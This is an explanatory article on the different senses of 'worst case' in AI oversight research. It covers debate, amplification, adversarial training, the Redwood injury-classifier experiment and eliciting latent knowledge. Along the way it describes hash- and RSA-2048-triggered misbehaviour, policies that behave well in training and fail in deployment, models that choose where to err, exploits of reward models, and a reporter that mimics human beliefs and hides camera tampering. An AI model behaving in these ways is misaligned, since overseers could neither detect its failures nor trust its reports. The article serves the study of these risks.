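# Distinct senses of "worst case" in arguments about AI oversight

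## What does "worst case" refer to in a claim about AI oversight?

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system accurate training feedback on work that its human supervisors could not reliably judge unaided. The term also covers proposed methods for solving this problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell just by reading it whether it will run. The institute describes the remedy as reducing a hard judgment to easier ones that people can make reliably. Cost is also a problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that drafts laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Someone has to be sure of every passage, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training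 label would be impractical.

Arguments about whether a weak overseer can supervise a strong system often depend on what happens in the worst case, but "worst case" has more than one meaning. The overseer is whoever supplies the feedback. An overseer who decides debates is called a judge, and one who supplies answers for training is called a labeler. Most of the argument concerns three proposals.

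### Debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong training

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a zero-sum game in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each states an answer to a question, the two take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and so on until they reach a point the judge can settle. The judge never sees the full set of considerations, only the one line of argument that the debaters thought decisive. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds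 in any particular setting as an empirical question.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a question into subquestions, puts those to copies of the current model and composes an answer from the replies. The model then learns to predict these answers. At the start the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can do alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those in turn. Christiano and colleagues tested this method on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can break up interesting real problems.

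Weak-to-strong training relies on a stronger model to learn well from poor feedback, without improving the feedback itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the gap the larger model closed between the small model's performance and its own performance after training on correct labels. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% with correct labels and 75% with weak labels, the large model has recovered half the gap. They typically found a recovery of roughly half on language tasks when a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4. Burns and colleagues distinguish this from scalable oversight because they aim to generalize beyond human supervision rather than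 improve it, but both approaches respond to the same worry about weak overseers.

### A guarantee is a sentence with blanks

Claims for all three methods take the form "the resulting system will answer correctly", with some qualification. The system answers according to a policy, the complete rule by which a trained model turns inputs into outputs. A full statement of the claim has to specify at least four things: the inputs on which the policy is right, whether the claim is about one particular policy or any policy that would have fitted the training data, which mistakes by the overseer it allows for, and which runs of the training procedure it covers. A writer can use "every" or "on average" for each of these, which makes sixteen different claims even before anyone chooses an error rate.

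The definition of a successful debate protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes the worst case over both questions and opponents. For every question whose correct answer is yes, an honest debater must convince the verifier (the judge, in the formal model) with probability at least $c$, where $c$ is above one half, against every possible opponent, including those with unlimited computing time. For every question whose correct answer is no, no opponent may convince the verifier with probability above $s$, where $s$ is below one half. The worst case over opponents is specific to debate. The definition treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers single questions. The oracle's answers may be random, but they define what counts as correct, so no outside standard could show them to be mistaken. The definition does not take a worst case over training runs. The theorems about debate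 establish when protocols of this kind exist.

General statements about AI safety often don't specify what the worst case is taken over. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts mainstream AI, which optimizes average-case performance, with alignment research, which "must bound worst-case outcomes". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends worst-case analysis as appropriate when the demand is for general guarantees. Both seem to be mainly about the conditions a deployed system may meet, and hence about inputs. But a reader could just as easily take either statement to be about an unlucky training run or a judge who errs at a bad moment, and would then look for quite different evidence.

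### The four senses

A little notation keeps the senses apart. Let $e(\pi, x)$ equal 1 when policy $\pi$ answers input $x$ wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly, and let $D$ be the distribution from which inputs come. An average-case guarantee is a bound on the error rate over that distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[e(\pi, x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

The *worst case over inputs* keeps the policy fixed and requires the claim to hold on every input, however rare. The relevant quantity is $\max_x e(\pi, x)$, which does not depend on the distribution $D$. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use the phrase this way in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, where they describe their debate protocol as correct "in a worst-case rather than an average-case sense". Their protocol makes honesty the best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier protocol they improve on leaves the debaters honest on all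 but a small fraction of questions. This worst case covers only questions, since Li and colleagues still model human judgment as an oracle and their result does not establish that a given training run will find the honest strategy.

The *worst case over policies* requires the claim to hold for every policy that does equally well on the training data. Write $F(S)$ for the set of policies that fit a training set $S$ equally well; the quantity is now

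$$\max_{\pi \in F(S)} \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[e(\pi, x)].$$

A claim about AI oversight can concern the maximum over policies of an average over inputs. Such a claim is worst-case over policies and average-case over inputs. It assigns no probabilities to the policies, so the maximum includes even policies that no training run would ever produce.

A claim about the *worst case over judge errors* must hold wherever a limited number of wrong judgments fall. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) sets the limit by assuming that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions from some distribution, and that no one knows which questions those are. Within that limit, the errors could be scattered harmlessly or could all fall on the points that decide an argument.

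A claim about the *worst case over training outcomes* must hold for whatever policy results from the random seed and the learning algorithm's inductive bias. The seed fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's initial parameters. Inductive bias is the algorithm's tendency to pick some policies over others that fit the data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in every application examined, models that performed equally well on ordinary test data diverged on stress tests, depending on choices as arbitrary as the seed.

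The senses about policies and about training outcomes are the easiest pair to confuse, because a training run outputs a policy. They differ in how they treat probability. An average over policies needs a weight for each policy, and the natural weight is the chance that training produces it, so a claim about the average policy is already a claim about training. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) complained that alignment researchers conflate similar arguments of this kind. Christiano's usage in *My research methodology* falls between the two senses. He describes solving alignment "in the worst case" as finding training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in a badly misaligned model, however the empirical facts about neural networks turn out. This standard is stricter than good results from the usual run but weaker than safety under every policy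 that fits the data, since a policy that training could not plausibly produce would not count against the method.

### One system and its worst cases

To see how far the figures can diverge, suppose a system must answer 1,000 yes/no questions, each equally likely to come up. A labeler answers 900 of them for training and gets 10 wrong. The other 100 never appear in training.

Three policies reproduce all 900 labels, including the 10 mistakes. Policy A answers all 100 unseen questions correctly, policy B gets 20 of them wrong, and policy C gets all 100 wrong. With the 10 inherited mistakes added, the totals are 10, 30 and 110 wrong answers out of 1,000, or error rates of 1%, 3% and 11%. Nothing in the training data favours one policy over another. The learning algorithm does have preferences, though, and training yields A with probability 90%, B with probability 9.9% and C with probability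 0.1%. The expected error rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.099 \times 3\% + 0.001 \times 11\% \approx 1.2\%.$$

Someone who wanted to describe the system favourably would quote that number, and it would be accurate, but no policy that anyone could deploy has that error rate. A developer who trains once gets a policy with an error rate of 1%, 3% or 11%.

Policy A, the lucky result, answers all 10 mislabeled questions wrong every time, so its worst-case error over inputs is 100%. B and C have the same worst-case error. When answers are simply right or wrong, the worst-case error over inputs is 100% if the policy gets even one question wrong and 0 otherwise, so this measure cannot distinguish a policy that errs on 1% of questions from one that errs on 11%. If users ask A a million questions, drawn evenly from the 1,000, it will give about 10,000 wrong answers, all to the same 10 questions. Asking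 one of those questions again produces the same wrong answer, so anyone who knows one can make the system fail at will.

The worst case over policies is 11%. No policy that reproduces the labels can do worse, even one not among the three listed, because any such policy makes exactly 10 mistakes on the training questions and at most 100 on the rest. The figure would stay at 11% even if the chance of getting C fell from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

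The figure for training outcomes does depend on those chances. Read strictly, it is 11% here too, since training can produce C. But if the algorithm's inductive bias ruled out C, the worst training outcome would drop to 3%, while the worst case over policies would stay at 11%. In practice nobody can show that a rare outcome has probability exactly zero, so a quantile is more informative. Here, the error rate is 3% or less in 99.9% of runs and 11% in the rest. A comment on Shlegeris's post calls this kind of measure "quantile-case" performance and places it between the worst case and the average. Engineers routinely measure user delays on large web services this way.

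Judge errors need one more ingredient, because so far it has not mattered where the 10 wrong labels fell. Any 10 mislabeled training questions leave policy A with the same 1% error rate. Now let the system also settle a larger question by a majority vote over 15 of the training questions, whose true answers are all yes. Eight wrong labels among those 15 turn the majority to no, and every policy that reproduces the labels then gives the wrong answer to the larger question. If the 10 errors land at random among the 900 training questions, the probability that at least eight of them hit those 15 is

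$$\sum_{j=8}^{10} \binom{15}{j}\binom{885}{10-j} \Big/ \binom{900}{10} \approx 3 \times 10^{-14},$$

well under one in a trillion. If an adversary places them, or if some systematic confusion leads the labeler to misread exactly this kind of question, the larger answer is wrong with certainty, and eight wrong labels out of 900 (0.9%) suffice. The labeler's accuracy is identical in both stories. Less lopsided votes are more fragile still: Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that depends on a majority of 99 published papers, where 50 support it and a single unsound paper among the 50 overturns the result.

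| What varies | What stays fixed | Average or random figure | Worst-case figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question asked | Policy A | 1% error | 100% error on each of 10 questions |
| The policy, among those that match the labels | The 900 labels | None without probabilities for the policies | 11% error |
| The training run | The 900 labels and the algorithm | 1.2% expected error | 11% error in one run in 1,000; at most 3% in the rest |
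| The place of 10 wrong labels | The number of wrong labels | Larger question wrong with probability below one in a trillion | Larger question wrong with certainty, from 8 labels |

Improving one row does not necessarily improve another. Correcting the 10 labels would reduce policy A's worst case over inputs to zero, and the larger question would also get the right answer. But C would still match every label and fail on all 100 unseen questions. A learning algorithm that always produced A would remove the danger from B and C but would not fix the 10 wrong answers.

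### When an average is enough

The value of an average-case guarantee depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over long periods does. Let $\rho$ bound how much any one decision can change expected utility, and let $k$ be the delay before the system can learn from a decision. The goal is to finish $T$ decisions with a total utility within $O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would have achieved. Since $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps working and retraining. Christiano argues that ordinary training would meet this standard if the objective were perfect, but he relies on heuristics for neural networks, since the known proof requires convexity, which their training losses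 lack. The bound offers no reassurance in high-stakes settings, where one decision can do irreversible damage.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) contains a safety argument whose claims differ in what they cover. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and was trained through debate. The developer must defend four claims. The first, about the outcome of training, is that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by switching to a different policy. The second is that in any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction of cases. This claim covers every equilibrium policy, including the worst, but averages over inputs. The third is that the error rate stays below a set limit during deployment because training continues. The fourth is that an error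 rate that low cannot lead to unacceptable results in this particular setting. The claim about error rates also rests on an assumption about the quality of human judgment. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in that judgment to average out over training, but they worry about systematic ones.

They do not think anyone can yet make the whole safety case convincingly. They name the claim about training as a major gap, because no one knows how to show that a model has not held back from strategies that would have earned it more reward. Experiments address smaller parts of the argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, studies whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal of correctness than a single adviser or the answer alone, in domains where researchers can check the truth. The paper describes this as a narrower prerequisite for such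 a safety case. This accuracy is an average over test questions, so a good result would not show where the judge fails.

Where the remaining failures fall matters if something other than chance determines it. In describing its 2025 alignment research agenda, UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats these failures as falling at random, according to the underlying distribution of data, while the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where they fall. Two systems can each be wrong 1% of the time, one through ignorance and the other by saving its wrong answers for the questions where they do most harm, and an average-case guarantee applies equally to both. Buhl and colleagues deal with the second kind of system by assuming that every error has the worst consequences available to a maximally competent adversary. They then try to limit those consequences by running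 the agent in an offline data center and having the developer reset it after each batch of work.

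## Can an overseen system be made safe on every input?

Even if an overseer correctly grades every output it checks, and the trained policy scores very well on average, those grades don't settle what the policy will do with inputs that never came up. Grading one answer may take several experts or many runs of the model, so the overseer can't do it for every answer once the policy is in use. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives rough proportions: a developer might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of outputs closely during training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment.

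Daniel Ziegler led that project at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. He told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that even a perfect training signal can leave "a system that perfectly plays the training game and then fails". Ziegler, crediting Paul Christiano, divides alignment into two problems. The first is scalable oversight, which debate and amplification are meant to solve. The second, which would remain even if the first were completely solved, is to get a system that avoids catastrophe every time, or very nearly, when nobody is giving feedback.

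How much this matters depends on the stakes. Good average behaviour is enough when they are low. For that case, Christiano gives a bound on the total loss over $T$ decisions on the order of $\rho k \sqrt{T}$, where $\rho$ is the most that can be lost on one decision and $k$ is the number of decisions before the system learns from it. The guarantee weakens as $\rho$ grows. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, learns from each one 100 decisions later, and can lose at most a dollar on any of them. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound is $1 \times 100 \times 1{,}000$, or 100,000 dollars, which is ten cents a decision. If the system could lose a million dollars on one decision, the bound would be 100 billion dollars, and a company worth 10 billion could go bankrupt on the first day without exceeding it.

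Low stakes are a property of the world the system works in. Christiano likes the assumption for that reason, since a researcher can't satisfy it by making convenient assumptions about the AI. Low stakes don't imply safety, though. He imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still do great harm there if people didn't understand the steps, but they would at least have time to collect data and retrain. The rest of this section concerns settings without that time, where some inputs are what *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "dangerous inputs", contexts in which an AI that went rogue could really succeed.

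### How much random testing can establish

The simplest safeguard is to test the finished policy on inputs drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Say it fails on each with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the largest $p$ that would still give such a record 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

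A million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the policy fails on at most about 3 inputs in a million. At that rate, it could fail about 3,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering that limit to 3 failures would take a billion tests without a failure, as many as there are uses.

It is easy to build a policy that exploits this gap between testing and use. For example, a policy could misbehave only when a cryptographic hash (a fixed-length string of bits that looks random) of its input begins with 24 zeros, which happens for about one input in 17 million. A million random tests have a 6% chance of including such an input, while a billion uses will include about 60. Filan quotes a version of this example with 80 zeros, which makes the trigger too rare for any random search to find.

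*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on inputs of this kind, contains a Bayesian version of the calculation. Start with every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and update on $n$ clean steps in training. The chance of at least one failure in $m$ steps of deployment is then

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses comes to 99.9%. This chance is low only when deployment is much shorter than testing, and commercial products are used far more than they are tested. A carefully trained policy is unlikely to fail half the time, so it is fair to start from a more optimistic assumption about its failure rate. But then most of the reassurance comes from whatever justified that assumption, and the tests add little.

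Testing gives more assurance if the world can survive one or two failures. With a tenth as many uses as tests, the same reasoning gives a 9% chance of at least one failure, but under 1% for two or more and under 0.1% for three or more. These figures assume that tests and uses are independent draws from one distribution, so they are unreliable if the world changes, or if the policy can tell a test from real use and choose when to fail.

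### Malign and benign failures

When Christiano set out the problem in 2018, he asked for a system that avoids one kind of failure on every input, rather than one that never makes mistakes. He called a failure *benign* when the system meets a novel situation, doesn't know how to handle it and performs poorly. Its behaviour may be erratic, or may serve an outside attacker, as a security hole does. A failure is *malign* when the system still behaves competently but applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures can do terrible damage in a high-stakes setting, as human incompetence can, but they don't systematically push the world away from what people value. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. Malign failures seemed to him less likely and possible to avoid entirely.

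In the notation used earlier, $e(\pi, x)$ marks any wrong answer. Let $c(\pi, x)$ equal 1 only when policy $\pi$ fails malignly on input $x$. The target is then a pair of conditions, worst-case for one kind of failure and average-case for the rest:

$$\max_x c(\pi, x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[e(\pi, x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

A policy that never answers meets the condition on $c$ but not the one on $e$. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts a similar notion from Christiano under the name "acceptability". A model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough, and requiring it to always behave acceptably should not make a hard task much harder. An honest mistake counts as acceptable.

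The boundary between an ordinary error and competent work against a person is less sharp than the notation suggests. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will find a strategy that scores well on the predicted preferences and badly on the real ones, so an ordinary error turns into competent work against the person. He hoped that training for corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction) would sharpen the distinction, but called this hope highly speculative.

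Christiano's target also needs an overseer who can recognise a malign failure from the input and the output. He relied on amplification to supply one significantly smarter than the model in training. The goal is then a model that never gives an output the overseer would diagnose as catastrophically bad. This goal covers the worst case over inputs but assumes the overseer's diagnosis is correct, so errors in the diagnosis need a separate argument.

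### Searching for the worst input

Christiano proposed three kinds of technique, none of which relies on random sampling. In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs on which the policy does something catastrophic, and the developer trains on those inputs. Christiano's main worry was that ordinary use of the system amounts to a more thorough search for failures than any adversary can carry out. Suppose the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year is a little under $2^{25}$ seconds, so an adversary searching for a year reaches the 24th failure. A thousand copies of the system running for a year amount to a thousand years of search and reach the 34th, so they encounter ten failures that the developer hasn't trained against.

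He suggested several ways to make the adversary's job easier. It could study the model's internals for clues. It could be credited with a success whenever it got the model to reason in a way that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances. It could even control part of the model's internal computation, though only within limits, since an adversary with unlimited control could make any model misbehave. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, commented that an adversary has to find every way the system could fail, because a single failure could be catastrophic. He thought it plausible that an adversary with enough information would manage this, but he didn't see how anyone would know that it had, and a worst-case guarantee requires that knowledge.

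Verification tries to prove that no input makes the system behave badly. Checking inputs one by one is impractical, because a text of 100 characters drawn from an alphabet of 30 can take more than $10^{147}$ forms, so practical methods prove something about whole regions of inputs at once. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, a leading method of 2022 could certify the right label for 77.8% of test images against very small changes. For changes three times that size, still invisible to people, the figure was 54.6%. By comparison, the best classifier without certificates labeled 91% of ordinary images correctly. These certificates also cover only small changes to a given image, while a catastrophe could begin with an input unlike anything in the test set.

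Specifying what the certificate should certify is harder, because nobody can write down a formula for "catastrophic". Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, since the developer would need it only during training. Shah replied that verification methods usually assume unlimited fast access to the specification, and that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than the training itself. Christiano answered that this need not hold if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard. If a randomly initialised model already has the property, or if every model has a close neighbour that does, then checking it might add little computation to training. Shah agreed that the extra computation was not a clear obstruction. The answer still depends on finding a property that is this easy to satisfy and also rules out every malign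 failure.

The third technique is transparency, or looking inside the model to see how it arrives at its answers. Christiano illustrated it with aliens who breed humans in a simulation to solve mathematical problems. From behaviour alone, the aliens might conclude that humans faithfully solve whatever problems they receive. Looking inside the humans' heads could reveal that they work only because they expect to die otherwise, and that they would behave very differently if they saw a way out.

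Christiano had a reason to expect transparency tools to work better for malign failures than for benign ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training, makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data, so a part of the model that does nothing on that data can't have become intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use machinery that also runs during training, where an inspector could look for it. Shah at first read this as an assumption that models generalise poorly outside their training data. Christiano replied that he meant only that the intelligent parts must do something in training, and Shah accepted this. Shah still regarded transparency as extra safety rather than a guarantee, because nobody can promise that the tools will show every failure in a form people understand.

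Christiano also warned that if a developer keeps training away the failures that the tools reveal, the process may select for failures that the tools can't reveal. He advised developers without great faith in the tools to treat even one visible potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

### Describing an input that nobody can produce

An ordinary adversary cannot find some inputs, however hard it searches. RSA-2048 is a very large number that is the product of two primes, and nobody has published its factors. A model could behave well unless its input contains them. It can quickly check a pair by multiplying, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. Someone may publish the factors years later, and the model could then encounter them in a news article. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives this example and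 a more ordinary one, in which a model looks for evidence of the date.

Relaxed adversarial training, another idea of Christiano's, asks the adversary only for a description of the input. "An input that contains a factorization of RSA-2048" is a valid description, or pseudo-input, even though nobody can write one out. The overseer then estimates how likely the model is to misbehave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model accordingly. For a description $\alpha$ the penalty approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

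$$\Pr(\text{input fits } \alpha) \times \Pr(\text{unacceptable} \mid \text{input fits } \alpha).$$

If the overseer thinks the factors have a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing and is certain that the model would then do harm, the penalty is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. This product can't exceed the true total probability of harm, and it equals that total when the description covers every bad input.

The probability in the first factor solves a problem in Christiano's original version, where an adversary could describe "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". Every model, however safe, would fail on such inputs by definition, so Christiano wanted to forbid these descriptions. With the product, the overseer can allow them, because the first factor is close to zero for a safe model.

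The overseer can't run the model on a factorization that nobody has, so it must predict the model's behaviour by examining its internals. The method requires the overseer to have well-calibrated estimates of what deployment will contain and what the model would do there, as well as transparency tools that the model can't fool. Since the overseer in this scheme is an amplified version of the model itself, a misaligned model would be helping to judge its own alignment. The essay presents these requirements as conditions for success and gives some reasons to think they can be met.

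### Redwood's experiment with injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood made the most direct early attempt to measure how far adversarial training can go. As a stand-in for catastrophe, they chose physical injury in fiction, which ordinary people could recognise but no program could check. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on fan fiction, received three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored each candidate for whether it introduced a new injury to any character. The system rejected high-scoring candidates and drew again, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure was an injury that the classifier let through.

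The team trained a baseline classifier on about 166,000 labeled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. In the manual round, contractors wrote stories containing injuries while watching the classifier's score, and could submit a story when its score fell below 5%. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and people checked the results. For the last round, the team built a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they would lower it. Each round gave the classifier new training examples, but the total number stayed the same.

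Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors took about twice as long to find a successful attack on the final classifier as on the baseline, averaging 26 minutes rather than 13 with the tool and 44 rather than 20 without it. On ordinary text they found no improvement. Among 100,033 fresh snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and both classifiers missed 2 of them. The test could hardly have detected a gain, since even a perfect classifier would only have reduced the misses from 2 to none.

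All four versions were already quite reliable, mainly because the team set a very strict cutoff. They rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which threw out roughly a quarter of harmless sentences but barely reduced quality. Raters preferred the filtered output 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, and Ziegler doubted that such a strict filter would preserve quality so well in a task that demands one particular outcome. The paper estimates that the final system let an injury through about 22 times in a million, with an upper confidence limit of 56. At the estimated rate, a hundred million sentences would contain about 2,200 injuries.

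Most of the attacks that contractors found were borderline, with injuries that a reader has to infer. In about an hour with the same tool, one researcher got the filter to pass a sentence in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. The adversary's skill therefore limited what the experiment could show. A follow-up analysis also found that the classifier had barely learned from the rewritten attacks. With an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it passed more than 99% of those held back from training, though contractors had labeled most of them injurious. The team came to suspect that much of the measured gain came from recognising telltale signs of these particular attacks. Ziegler told Filan the results were "a little bit disappointing".

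Nearly all of these failures were benign in Christiano's sense. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and let injuries through because it didn't understand the sentence. Ziegler afterwards wanted tasks in which a system can cause a catastrophe only by coherently working towards it, since refraining from a deliberate plan should be easier for a model than understanding every ambiguous sentence. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that adversarial training by moderately skilled people misses failures, but only weak evidence about whether malign failures can be avoided.

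### The overseer's helpers have worst inputs too

Training a policy often requires other models, such as a reward model that stands in for human ratings or a model that judges debates. Each helper is a fixed policy that fails on some inputs, and the main system supplies its inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that this makes the helper's worst case matter more than the main system's. When the helper's score is the training signal, an output that fools the helper earns the same reward as a good one, so training searches for such outputs. FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk as high for learned reward models and for debate, and lower for imitation of human examples, where training only moves the model towards a fixed set of demonstrations. They call these ratings subjective.

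In 2022 researchers trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because Go programs are trained to beat every opponent, and KataGo also searches ahead before each move. KataGo's average play was superb, but an opponent could still steer it into positions it misjudged.

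The group knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. In March 2023 they gave a 20% chance that anyone would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that a solution would come later, and a 35% chance that it would never come. Those estimates, like the Go result, are more than three years old and don't show how well a current model would resist an attack. But the incentive to search for errors doesn't depend on the generation of the model. A helper that errs on one input in a million may look excellent in random tests, but a system that gains reward from that input has a reason to look for it.

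## How bad can a policy be and still fit the training data?

The search for bad inputs starts with a finished policy. Before training, a developer can ask how bad the worst policy that fits the training data could be. Simple counting gives a discouraging answer.

Suppose there are $N$ possible yes/no questions and the training set $S$ labels $n$ of them, all correctly. A policy that matches the labels can answer each of the other $N-n$ questions either way, so $2^{N-n}$ policies fit equally well, and one of them gets every unlabeled question wrong. Let $D(S)$ be the probability that a question asked in deployment is one of the labeled ones. Then the worst-case error rate among these policies is $1 - D(S)$.

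In the earlier example, with 900 of 1,000 questions labeled, policies A, B and C were three of the $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) policies that fit the labels. People rarely ask a language model a question in exactly the words of a training example, so $D(S)$ is close to zero and the worst case is close to 100%.

The formula doesn't depend on how the labels were produced, so debate, amplification and a panel of experts all get the same figure if they label the same questions. Averaging over the policies that fit doesn't distinguish the methods either, because exactly half of those policies answer any given unlabeled question wrongly. The objection that some bad policy fits the data therefore applies to debate, amplification and ordinary classifiers such as spam filters, and by itself it gives no reason to prefer one training method to another.

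### Same data, different policies

Most of those $10^{30}$ policies are absurd, and no network would learn them. But trained networks do sometimes match the same data and then behave very differently elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy read that the reason was affordability, the other that it was love of America. Both then received identical fine-tuning on chats expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie, which were consistent with either reason. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

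Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a more drastic case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They fine-tuned a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Each question began with a tag, A or B. Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions, and Bob did the reverse. The team then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the tag.

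A character who answered both kinds would have earned as much reward as Alice, but the model had never learned to play such a character. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove, for an idealised mixture of fixed policies, that reward training drives the weight of every lower-scoring policy to zero. It does not remove a policy that ties for the top score, however badly that policy behaves on other inputs. They built their model to fail and call such models existence proofs, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training fails this way.

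### The diamond and the camera

To distinguish two training methods by their worst-case policies, someone has to describe a particular bad policy that fits the data from one method but not the data from the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this into a research method. Its central example is a vault that protects a diamond.

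An AI operates the locks and other machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the AI carries out whichever plan leads to a video that people like. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report facts like this one.

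The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can label the answers in simple situations, where they can tell what happened. The developer trains the reporter on those labels and hopes it will also answer honestly in complicated situations.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both get a perfect score in training. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and infers what a person watching it would believe. In every training situation the person's belief is correct, so the two give the same answers. When a plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond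 is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the labelers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces them.

The human simulator is a much more specific problem than the one the counting argument raises. It computes what the labelers themselves computed, so it is a more natural thing for a network to learn than an arbitrary function that happens to agree with the labels. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that training would produce it. They find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, which reports honestly, but they want either an argument that it will or a different training method. The reply that gradient descent probably finds the direct translator may be right, but it is a prediction about training and doesn't supply that argument.

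### Propose, break, repeat

Their method is a game between a builder and a breaker, and one researcher can play both roles in turn. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a situation and a bad reporter that the strategy could produce there. The builder may object that the story is inconsistent or implausible, an objection that rules out most of the policies in the counting argument. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. Borderline cases don't count, so to win, the breaker must show that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew better.

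Several rounds of the game concern better training data. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer and then label the result from inside knowledge. If the operator exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software and the observer checks only three others, a reporter that simulated the observer would now get the answer wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all hundred. It would get every training question right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

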